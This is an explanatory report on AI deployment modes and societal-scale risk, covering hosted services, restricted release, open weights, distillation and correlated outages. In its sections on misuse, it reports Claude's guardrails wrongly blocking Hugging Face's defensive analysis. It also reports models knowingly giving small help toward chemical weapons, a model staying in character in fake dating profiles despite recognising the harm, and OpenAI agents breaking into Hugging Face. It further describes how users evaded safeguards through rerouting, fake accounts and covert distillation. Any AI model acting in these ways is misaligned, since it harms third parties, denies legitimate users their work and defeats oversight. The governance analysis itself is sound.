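# Deployment architecture of advanced AI and societal-scale risk

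## Ways to deploy an advanced AI system

Deployment means putting a trained AI model to use. A developer can run the model on its own computers and let the public reach it over the internet, install it on the machines of a customer such as a bank or a ministry, publish it for anyone to download, or keep it for its own staff. The choice affects who can use the model and how the developer can respond to a mistake. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can switch the model off the same day, but if it has published the model, it can only ask people to stop using it.

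A deployment mode determines who holds a model's weights, who runs the model, who may use it, and who can observe and stop that use. Real deployments often have features of two modes, so the modes need careful definitions.

### Models, systems and weights

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between "model" and "system", terms people often use interchangeably. The model is the trained neural network, including its architecture and weights. The system is an application built around the model, with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be used in many systems with different risks. For example, *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its most capable model, lists a phone app, a desktop program for office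 work, a coding tool, and an API, which is an interface through which other companies' software can send requests to the model. Each is a separate system built around the same model.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are set during training and stored as files that anyone with access can copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in about four bits, or half a byte, each. That comes to roughly 1.4 terabytes, the figure in Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the downloaded files at 1,561 gigabytes, which a few ordinary disks can hold.

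Running the model is much harder than storing it. The hardware computes the output one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and it needs the weights in fast memory to do so. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, because it sends the token through 16 of 896 "expert" sub-networks. But different tokens go to different experts, so the operator still has to keep all of them in fast memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for serving models, gives eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X as the easiest setup, and says that Nvidia's B200 generation needs at least sixteen. Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more accelerators to serve many people efficiently, though the eight-chip setups are enough to run the model.

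Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get a full system, because the files do not include the filters, account checks and logs that a hosting company puts around the model.

### Five questions that define the modes

Five questions separate the modes:

1. Who holds the weights?
2. Who runs the hardware?
3. Who sets the rules of use?
4. Who can see the use?
5. Who can withdraw the system?

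A company may set rules for its customers but have no way to see how they use the model, in which case the rules rest on trust and contract. Anyone who holds the model's weights can run it and also fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that fine-tuning can override safety measures even when nobody intends it to.

| Mode | Holds the weights | Runs the hardware | Sets the rules of use | Can see the use | Can withdraw the system |
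|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Provider | Provider, on machines it owns or rents | Provider | Provider | Provider, for everyone at once |
| Restricted release | Provider | Provider, on machines it owns or rents | Provider, which also selects the users | Provider | Provider, for one user or for all |
| On-premise installation | Developer, with a copy on the customer's machines | Customer | Developer by contract; customer day to day | Customer; developer only if the customer shares data | Customer; developer only by contract or a technical lock |
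| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads them | Each operator, or a cloud company it pays | Each operator, within the licence and the law | Each operator | Each operator, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |
| Single-owner system | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Internal deployment | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The bottom two rows are nearly identical on these five questions, but they describe different arrangements. A single-owner system is one that a company, state or person keeps for its own use, whether or not it built the system. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. A developer can run a public service and an internal deployment at the same time, and the internal model is often newer.

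### The range from closed to open

Hurel and colleagues use the usual distinction between closed models, which are available only through interfaces that the provider controls, and open models, whose weights can be downloaded. This works as a first approximation, but access varies a lot within both categories. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from most closed to most open: fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can access and outsiders may not know exist; staged release, in which the developer gradually widens access; hosted access through a website or app; access through an API, which allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning; downloadable weights; and full openness, in which every component is public, including the training data. By that standard, K3 is downloadable rather than fully open, because Moonshot AI has not released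 its complete training data.

Developers can also gate access by selecting who may use the model, which Solaiman treats as a separate choice from where the model runs. Gating works better for a hosted model because the provider can revoke access, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can pass the files on. Developers can also lose control of the access level they chose. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

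Solaiman's range orders systems by how much of them outsiders receive. As systems become more open, audits and community research get easier, but misuse gets harder to control. The five questions separate some deployments that the range does not. On-premise installation has no level of its own in the range (the nearest match is a gated download), and a laboratory prototype and a finished system that a government uses every day would both fall at the closed end.

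Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone the means to use them. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have the money, hardware, skills and tools to use it. They estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at reduced numerical precision, which cost about $200,000 without servers. At the original precision and with the longest inputs, it took twelve chips, at about $300,000. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has roughly seven times as many parameters, and its weights are of little use to most individuals. According to Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, only organisations with large computing resources can fully exploit them.

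Two qualifications to the hardware barrier matter for risk. First, an operator can rent the hardware instead of owning it. Hyperstack got K3 working on rented machines for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, using spot capacity, which is spare capacity that the cloud company can take back. Hyperstack sells such rentals and has a reason to make them look easy. But even at several times that price, a criminal group with funds could afford it, though a hobbyist could not. Second, the barrier depends heavily on the size of the model. Solaiman and colleagues point to an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from (trained to imitate) DeepSeek's reasoning model, that could run on a personal computer.

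Because it is easier to use, a closed model with a good chat interface can reach far more people than an open one that needs an engineer to set it up, and some of those people will have bad intentions. The term "closed" refers to who holds the weights, so a closed model can still have many users.

### Where current systems fall

ChatGPT is the clearest example of a hosted service. OpenAI holds the weights, runs the model, writes the rules and can close an account or retire a model. It can also see how people use the product, at least in aggregate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on aggregated data about people's interactions with ChatGPT's individual plans. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026), or about one in seven people worldwide.

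In a restricted release, a developer opens a model only to users it has vetted. For example, it might give only vetted security teams access to a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Governance researchers call this kind of arrangement structured access. The provider keeps all the powers that OpenAI has over ChatGPT and also chooses the users. The weak point is that the provider cannot fully check whether an approved user shares a password or a screen with somebody else, a problem Solaiman identifies in gating generally.

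A model on a classified government cloud is harder to categorize because either the developer or the government may control it. If the developer's own staff operate the model, see the requests and can switch it off, it is a hosted service with one customer. If the government runs the machines and the developer cannot see what happens on them, it is an on-premise installation, even if the contract calls it something else. Secrecy makes the second arrangement more likely because it limits which of the developer's employees may see the system or its use. The terms of each agreement, such as OpenAI's with the US Department of War, have to be read case by case.

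Kimi K3 is deployed in several ways at once. Moonshot AI hosts it for paying users, and since 27 July 2026, amid a US dispute over open weights, anyone has been able to download it. A company can then run its copy on its own premises without asking Moonshot AI. The model card on Dell's site, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, names a compatible Dell server. Leung reports that Moonshot AI suspended new subscriptions when demand for the hosted version exceeded its computing capacity. Such a limit doesn't affect anyone who already has the weights and the machines to run them.

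Moonshot AI still sets some rules for the published weights, mostly about commercial use and attribution. Its licence lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model, but a business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The licence requires users to obey the law but does not otherwise restrict dangerous uses, and Moonshot AI would have to learn of a violation before it could sue.

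GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of an unreleased laboratory model. OpenAI abandoned its launch in September 2026 because the model too often went outside its intended scope, according to Denar.mk's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*, a Macedonian news report. Such a model is internally deployed if OpenAI's staff use it for their work, but not if its weights are only stored, though a thief could still take them.

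### Agent software on a user's machine

Agents are a common product that doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. An agent is software that lets a model take actions as well as write text. Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's coding agent, runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands) on the user's own computer, while the model it calls can run on Moonshot AI's servers. When the user sets a task, the program sends the request and the relevant files to the server. The model may reply with an instruction to edit a file or run a test, which the program carries out locally before sending back the result. This repeats until the task is finished.

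The provider holds the weights and computes the replies on its own hardware, but the actions take place on the user's hardware. Both parties set rules. Moonshot AI warns that its K3 model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, and advises people who need firm boundaries to write them into the system prompt or a file of standing instructions. The provider sees whatever the program sends it and may see nothing else that happens on the user's machine. It can halt the agent by refusing the next request, but it cannot restore a deleted file or stop a process that the agent has already started.

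On balance this is a hosted service, because the provider can still cut off the model. That classification can easily change, however, because the agent program and the model behind it are separable. Moonshot AI tested K3 inside its own agent program and inside Claude Code, a rival company's. A user who connects the same program to a downloaded copy of K3 has switched to an open-weight arrangement, though the screen may look the same. By contrast, OpenAI gives each of its "dots" agents a remote computer in the cloud for web tasks, so it hosts both the model and the place where the agent works. The resulting purchases and account changes still happen elsewhere.

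### Scale and distribution of risk

Societal-scale risk is the risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity. The term follows *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies such risks by whose actions lead to them. *TASRA* separates harm to individuals from harm to an entire society, but counts individual harms as societal once they are widespread enough.

The EU AI Act uses a related term, "systemic risk", for the risk from models whose high-impact capabilities significantly affect the EU market, either through their reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or society as a whole. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) adopts this definition. It reviews 86 academic papers and identifies 13 categories of systemic risk, including loss of control, warfare and the concentration of power. The categories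 reflect what academics worry about, but the paper did not judge how plausible any of the risks were.

The Act's definition puts reach and severity side by side, and for comparing deployment modes it helps to pull them apart. The scale of a risk is how bad the worst outcome is. Its distribution is who causes the harm, who bears it and how often it happens. Take two invented cases. In one, a thousand small incidents a year each harm 100 people. In the other, a single disaster that would harm 100 million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. The expected harm is the same:

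$$1{,}000 \times 100 = \tfrac{1}{1{,}000} \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000 \text{ people a year}$$

Yet a society can learn from the small incidents and adjust, and it may not recover from the disaster. An average hides this completely.

Who bears the harm also matters. If a hosted assistant gives bad medical advice, most of the victims are its users. If somebody uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims include patients who never used the model or agreed to any terms of use.

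The scale of the risk depends on more than how a system is deployed. Publishing a weak model does not make it more capable, and a very capable model may be dangerous even if it runs only on one company's servers. Similarly, Recital 110, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists release and distribution strategies as one of many influences on systemic risk, along with a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the ease of removing its guardrails.

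### Centralised development and centralised deployment

Arguments about whether AI should be "centralised" often conflate how many organisations build advanced models with how many run them. One company trained Kimi K3, and any number of operators may now run it. Several developers can also each run a closed hosted service, which gives users a choice even if none of the developers publishes its weights. Mediasat reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and that Anthropic had about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026.

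A company can release a system openly without opening up its development. Solaiman observes that even when large companies open-source a system, the people who contribute to building it are still those working towards the company's interests. Everyone who downloads Moonshot AI's K3 starts from the company's choices about training data and behaviour. They can alter the model by fine-tuning it, but few could afford to train a comparable one from scratch.

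After publication, hardware and licensing can concentrate deployment again. Digital Trends expects cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer K3 at scale, and the licence requires larger hosting businesses to make an agreement with Moonshot AI. Fairly few organisations may therefore serve a model of this size to the public, although many more could run a private copy and nobody has a list of them. A regulator could easily find the public hosts but would struggle to count the private copies. A rule that applied only to developers would cover Moonshot AI but not the people running those copies.

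## Hosted services and control by the provider

The safety case for hosted services depends mostly on the provider's power to screen requests and cut users off. Shevlane (2022) sets out that case at length in *Structured Access*. His main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI did not publish but let approved users access through an API. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with an AI system and from modifying or copying it to escape the controls. Restricted release is a strict form of structured access, but an ordinary hosted service with enforced rules also counts.

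### The case for structured access

Shevlane's argument rests on six premises:

1. A capable model has harmful uses as well as good ones, and people can retrain a harmless model for harmful ends.
2. A developer cannot separate good uses from bad by publishing some information and withholding the rest. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone without that code could do nothing with the model, and anyone who found a substitute online could do everything.
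3. A model is a tool as well as a file, and people can use the tool without holding the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.
4. Rules on use only hold if users cannot strip them out, so the developer also has to prevent modification and copying.
5. Remote hosting enforces both kinds of control better than software on the user's own machine, because the developer can monitor use, block violators and change the rules later.
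6. Nobody can reliably forecast what a new model will do to the world, so the power to withdraw it is valuable.

A developer that has kept a model's weights can still reverse course after the model's effects become visible. This addresses what Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, calls the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become visible.

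The argument also needs a premise that Shevlane doesn't list, that a provider who sees a request can tell what it is for. This is plausible for his own examples, such as spam, but much less so for advanced biology, where people developing vaccines and people developing weapons may ask the same questions. The fourth premise has a weak point too. Keeping the weights secret stops people from copying the file, but users can still train another model on the answers they receive. Evidence from 2026 bears on both premises.

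### One request from login to withdrawal

In May 2026, a user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The application suggested that civilians were running the project, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the case, along with other activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The case is a useful example because it involved most of the controls a hosted service has.

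Users need an account before they can send anything, and the provider can ask for a payment card or proof of identity and refuse people in countries it doesn't serve. These checks deter casual abuse and make later bans harder to evade, but they fail against people who use a false or stolen identity. The virologists behind the chikungunya request worked where Anthropic offers no service and used a platform that disguised their location. In a separate case, criminals ran attacks for about three weeks with a stolen API key. Identity checks also cannot establish intent. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm.

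The request then goes through a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise dangerous subjects. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked the chikungunya request. Anthropic built it mainly to keep novices from getting the information needed to make known biological weapons, and this is the risk it reduces most. It does little to reduce the risk from research that could produce either a drug or a poison. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and a program for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. The classifier let most of this work through, as it was designed to do.

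Screening can also block legitimate users. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to use Claude to analyse the attack. Claude's guardrails misclassified their work as an attempted exploit, so the company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

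If a request gets past the classifier, the model may still decline it, because its developer trained it to refuse certain things. Refusal can cover cases that no filter was built for, but it depends heavily on how a task looks to the model. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more open to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer. In some of those tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. In another of Anthropic's cases, an app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, with instructions that looked like ordinary role-play. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

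A classifier can also check the reply before the user sees it, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous answer. It cannot help when the text itself is harmless but the user puts it to harmful use. For example, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to draft price enquiries and tender documents as part of an effort to get goods around European trade controls. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane on its own.

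The provider needs logs to see a pattern like that. After the classifier blocked the chikungunya request, Anthropic's investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military affiliations. Logs also helped expose a cell in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and had spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed it. But logging mostly works after the fact, and some customers, including the chikungunya platform, buy a service under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. Closing this gap reduces privacy, because a provider that wants to find the few weapons researchers among its users has to be able to examine everybody's use. Shevlane thinks providers can monitor in ways that preserve privacy, but Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to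 advanced biology.

Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya request and worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform again through consumer subscriptions under new names. The platform had also been changed so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. A ban also leaves users with whatever they have already built. The Yemeni cell had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned it, and already had a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

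As a last resort, a provider can change the service for everyone. Anthropic used its misuse cases to strengthen its filters, and it recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. A provider can also withdraw a model entirely. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, in June 2026 the US government limited access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Withdrawing a model cuts off all its legitimate users at once and doesn't affect other companies' models.

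### How much the bans achieved

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 in its January edition and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 in its July edition, about eight times as many. The increase is hard to interpret because it could come from better detection, a larger user base or more fraud, and because a person who opens ten accounts after losing one can add ten to the total.

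The individual biology cases are more informative. In the one that best supports hosted control, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's better models, so the researcher did all of it on two of the company's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The project went ahead, but Anthropic estimates that the researcher mostly got clerical help with data analysis and study design.

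In a contrasting case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour and included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the dosing. The classifier didn't block it because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous.

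These accounts come from Anthropic, which runs the service and benefits if people conclude that hosting is safer. It can also report only what it caught. Still, the cases aren't flattering to the company, and it doesn't claim that Claude brought anybody close to a biological weapon. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which it could not have done if it had published the model's weights, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

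Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users, because a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work. For advanced biology, this amounts to giving up Shevlane's unstated premise that seeing a request is enough to judge it. The provider also has to know something about the user and their institution.

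### Copying a hosted model

Distillation, or training one model to imitate another, is a common and legitimate technique when the owner of the original model agrees. Anthropic alleges that seven Chinese laboratories have covertly distilled Claude since February 2026, using fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. These are a competitor's allegations, though Anthropic describes its attributions as high-confidence.

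Shevlane foresaw this kind of copying and suggested limits on how often each user can query a model. Anthropic's figures show why such limits are weak. In one ten-day period, it says, Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the load was spread evenly, that is

$$\frac{300{,}000}{5{,}380 \times 10} \approx 5.6 \text{ requests per account per day,}$$

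which is less than many ordinary users send. Alibaba's campaign was more conspicuous. At its peak it ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. To catch the quieter kind, the provider has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together. Anthropic says it now looks for links of this sort instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time.

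Copying does more lasting damage to provider control than most single acts of misuse, because the provider has no control over the resulting model. Anthropic points out that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, and says its own experiments produced models that could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contained little on those subjects. It alleges that Alibaba used the transcripts to train several versions of its Qwen models, and that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) used Claude's reasoning to prepare training data for its GLM models. Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM models, so if Anthropic is right, some of what Claude can do is already in files that anyone can download, though nobody outside Z.ai can say how much.

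Anthropic has made copying its models harder by showing users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and by requiring suspicious accounts to verify their identity. It also reports that Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, gave up because the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

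### Hosting does not guarantee safeguards

According to Anthropic, Z.ai chose those two targets because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. When its requests were refused, the chikungunya platform likewise passed them to a competitor's model. Hosting lets a provider screen and refuse requests, but the provider has to choose to do so, pay for it and accept that some customers will be annoyed. A determined user only needs to find the most permissive service with a good enough model.

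Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, shows that a model's safeguards can lag far behind its abilities. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Yet it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

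The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, without any stated bad intention. It also complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The two evaluations are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled the exploit-building ones. That would mean GLM-5.2 refuses requests that sound malicious but helps with the same work when the user states no harmful purpose.

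CAISI ran the model on its own servers and cautioned that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results. A company that hosts a model can put classifiers in front of it even if the model never refuses, so Z.ai could make its own service considerably safer than the weights it publishes. It would lose some business by doing so, and anyone who objected to the classifiers could download the weights instead.

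### Restricted release

When a capability is so dangerous that a provider doesn't want to rely on screening the general public, the provider can serve different versions of the same model to different accounts. For example, CAISI measured the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with the outer layer of safeguards turned off, while the public versions keep it on. A provider could give a vetted security team the same kind of access.

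Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), Anthropic did not open the model to the general public and planned to make it available through a program called Project Glasswing. CAISI's results help explain this decision. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points. GPT-5.5 reached 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

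OpenAI gives users different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. The generally available version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to expand that group over time.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities and, in August 2026, delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners had access. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer restrict who used the model.

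Vetting leaves the provider with far fewer accounts to monitor, and it seems to help prevent copying. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. But defenders outside the program don't get access, and Hugging Face's trouble with Claude's guardrails shows how such limits can make it harder to respond during an attack. Restricted access also gives an advantage to whoever the provider selects, which can become a source of power.

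### The defenders' head start

The main argument for restricted release in cybersecurity is that it buys time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in a passage of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, treats access to the best closed systems as a chance to act before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. The defenders' head start is the time until others have the capability, minus the time that defenders need to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed:

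$$H = T_{\text{others}} - (T_{\text{find}} + T_{\text{fix}} + T_{\text{install}})$$

All times are measured from the day defenders get access. If $H$ is positive, the fixes are in place before attackers have an equivalent tool. If $H$ is negative, users are exposed for a period of length $|H|$.

AISI's comparisons put GLM-5.2 about four to seven months behind closed models of similar cyber ability, so take 120 days as a cautious value for $T_{\text{others}}$. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose a software company needs 30 days to find the important flaws in its product and 20 days to write and test the fixes, and most of its customers install them within 40 days. Then

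$$H = 120 - (30 + 20 + 40) = 30 \text{ days.}$$

A hospital that uses the same software might update its equipment only twice a year. With 180 days for installation, its head start is $120 - 230 = -110$ days, so it is exposed for more than three months. Even with a lag of seven months (about 210 days), it would be exposed for 20 days.

A better model mainly shortens the first two steps, finding and fixing. It does little for the hospital, whose delay comes from scheduling downtime and testing old equipment. Restricted release therefore protects organisations that update quickly much more than those that don't, unless the program also addresses installation.

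The formula is also somewhat optimistic, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerable version of the software and the patch, and asks it to build an attack. Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit recently patched flaws this way. Anyone who hasn't installed a fix may be in danger as soon as it comes out, even from attackers with weaker models. Theft of the restricted model, or a leak by an approved user, would also shorten $T_{\text{others}}$.

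By this measure, Z.ai's two weeks look close to useless, since the same 90 days of work gives $14 - 90 = -76$ days. This is a bit unfair to Z.ai, because defenders with access to stronger closed models had been working for months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

People also disagree about how long $T_{\text{others}}$ is. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models near the state of the art in hacking would significantly speed up the threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports his warning, also reports a result that suggests a longer lag. American and British government evaluators tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome. The most capable closed models, with safeguards off, did so on 20 on average. An open model can therefore be a few months behind on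 overall scores but considerably further behind on the attacks that matter most. A single figure for the lag probably understates the head start against the worst attacks and overstates it against simpler ones.

### Two objections to provider control

Some critics argue that a cheap, easy-to-use public service spreads risk more widely than published weights do, because many more people can use it. This is largely right for harms that need volume but little skill. One studio used Claude for fake dating profiles that sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and reached at least 25,000 people, and it needed only what an ordinary customer could get.

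For rare and severe misuse, it depends on whether dangerous users stay where they are. Suppose a hosted model has 100 million users and a comparable open model has 1 million, and that one user in a million wants to do something terrible. That makes 100 such people on the hosted service and one with the open model. If the hosted safeguards fail 5% of the time and the open model always complies, then

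$$100 \times 0.05 = 5 \quad \text{against} \quad 1 \times 1 = 1,$$

and the hosted service does more harm, as the critics say. But if the 95 people whom the hosted service turned away switch to the open model, the open model helps 96. The numbers are invented, but the chikungunya platform and Z.ai's distillation campaign both involved people who moved to more permissive models when they met resistance. People with enough skill and money to do severe damage are also the most likely to manage the move. This doesn't excuse the hosted provider from responsibility for its five, and it could reduce that number by keeping its most dangerous capabilities for vetted users while the cheap service stays open to everyone else.

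The other objection is that revoking access affects only the provider's own customers. For example, in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so anybody who lost access to Claude had a free alternative. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes how, a week later, officials were still debating how to release the two Claude models, while developers were praising GLM-5.2 for matching the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8.

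GLM-5.2 was a weaker alternative, however, at least for hacking. CAISI rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and clearly below those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Cutting off a dangerous user therefore sets him back by roughly the gap between the provider's model and the best one he can get elsewhere. This has some effect if the provider's model is at the frontier, but almost none if it is no better than a free download. Providers can extend the effect a little by warning each other, as Anthropic did when it passed its findings on the chikungunya platform to other AI laboratories. Those laboratories could then close accounts on their own services, but they could not reach copies of a model running on somebody else's machines.

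## Correlated failure when many depend on one system

A provider that can fix a hosted model for everyone at once can also break it for everyone at once. When many users share a model, a provider or a flaw, their systems tend to fail together. People often treat this as one risk, but it covers four different events. Take a group of hospitals that use the same AI model to sort incoming patients by urgency:

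- In an outage, the model stops answering. Staff notice immediately and go back to sorting patients by hand.
- In a shared error, the model keeps answering but misjudges the same kind of patient in every hospital. Staff may not notice for months.
- In a shared security breach, an attacker finds one way in that works against all the hospitals, for example by breaking into the provider or by finding an input that gets round the model's safeguards.
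- In a shared change of behaviour, the provider updates the model, which then ranks some patients differently. Nothing has broken, but the hospitals tested the old version.

A backup model from another company helps a lot in an outage, provided the two companies don't rely on the same data centre. It helps much less with errors if both companies' models make the same ones.

### How correlation changes the worst case

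Suppose $N$ users depend on AI systems, and each user's system fails in a given month with probability $p$. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two users' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is $Np$, whatever $r$ is. But the variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from its average, depends heavily on $r$. Each user adds $p(1-p)$ to it, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of users adds $rp(1-p)$, so

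$$\text{Var} = Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\,r\,p(1-p) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r].$$

For 1,000 hospitals with a 1% chance of failure each, this gives:

| Correlation $r$ | Mean failures | Standard deviation | Mean of the squared number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 | 10,000 |

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of failing in any given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that 30 or more hospitals fail in the same month is less than one in a million. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 hospitals fail together in one month out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other months.

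At $r = 0.1$, how bad the worst month gets depends on what causes the correlation. In one simple case, the hospitals fail independently in 90% of months, and in the other 10% they either all fail, with a 1% chance, or all keep working. The chance that every hospital fails together is then $0.1 \times 0.01$, or one in 1,000 each month, which is about once in 83 years. Other causes with the same $r$ would produce medium-sized failures more often and total ones less often.

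When failures are correlated, adding more users does little to reduce the risk that an unusually large share fail at once. If a million hospitals each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the share that failed would typically differ from 1% by only 0.01 percentage points. With a correlation of $r = 0.1$ between failures, it would differ by about 3 points, whether there were a thousand hospitals or a million.

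The average harm stays the same only if each failure does the same amount of damage regardless of how many others happen. This is unlikely for hospitals, because neighbouring hospitals can take the patients if ten fail, but not if all of them fail. The last column of the table shows that if damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the average damage is about 91 times higher under perfect correlation than under independence.

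### Outages in 2025 and 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all went down. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reports that outages at AI companies are common, but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that problems at Grok and Claude began at about 6:30 Pacific time. Grok was down for three and a half hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error began cutting some users off from ChatGPT at about 7:43, and that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for Claude's errors, which ended by 9:16.

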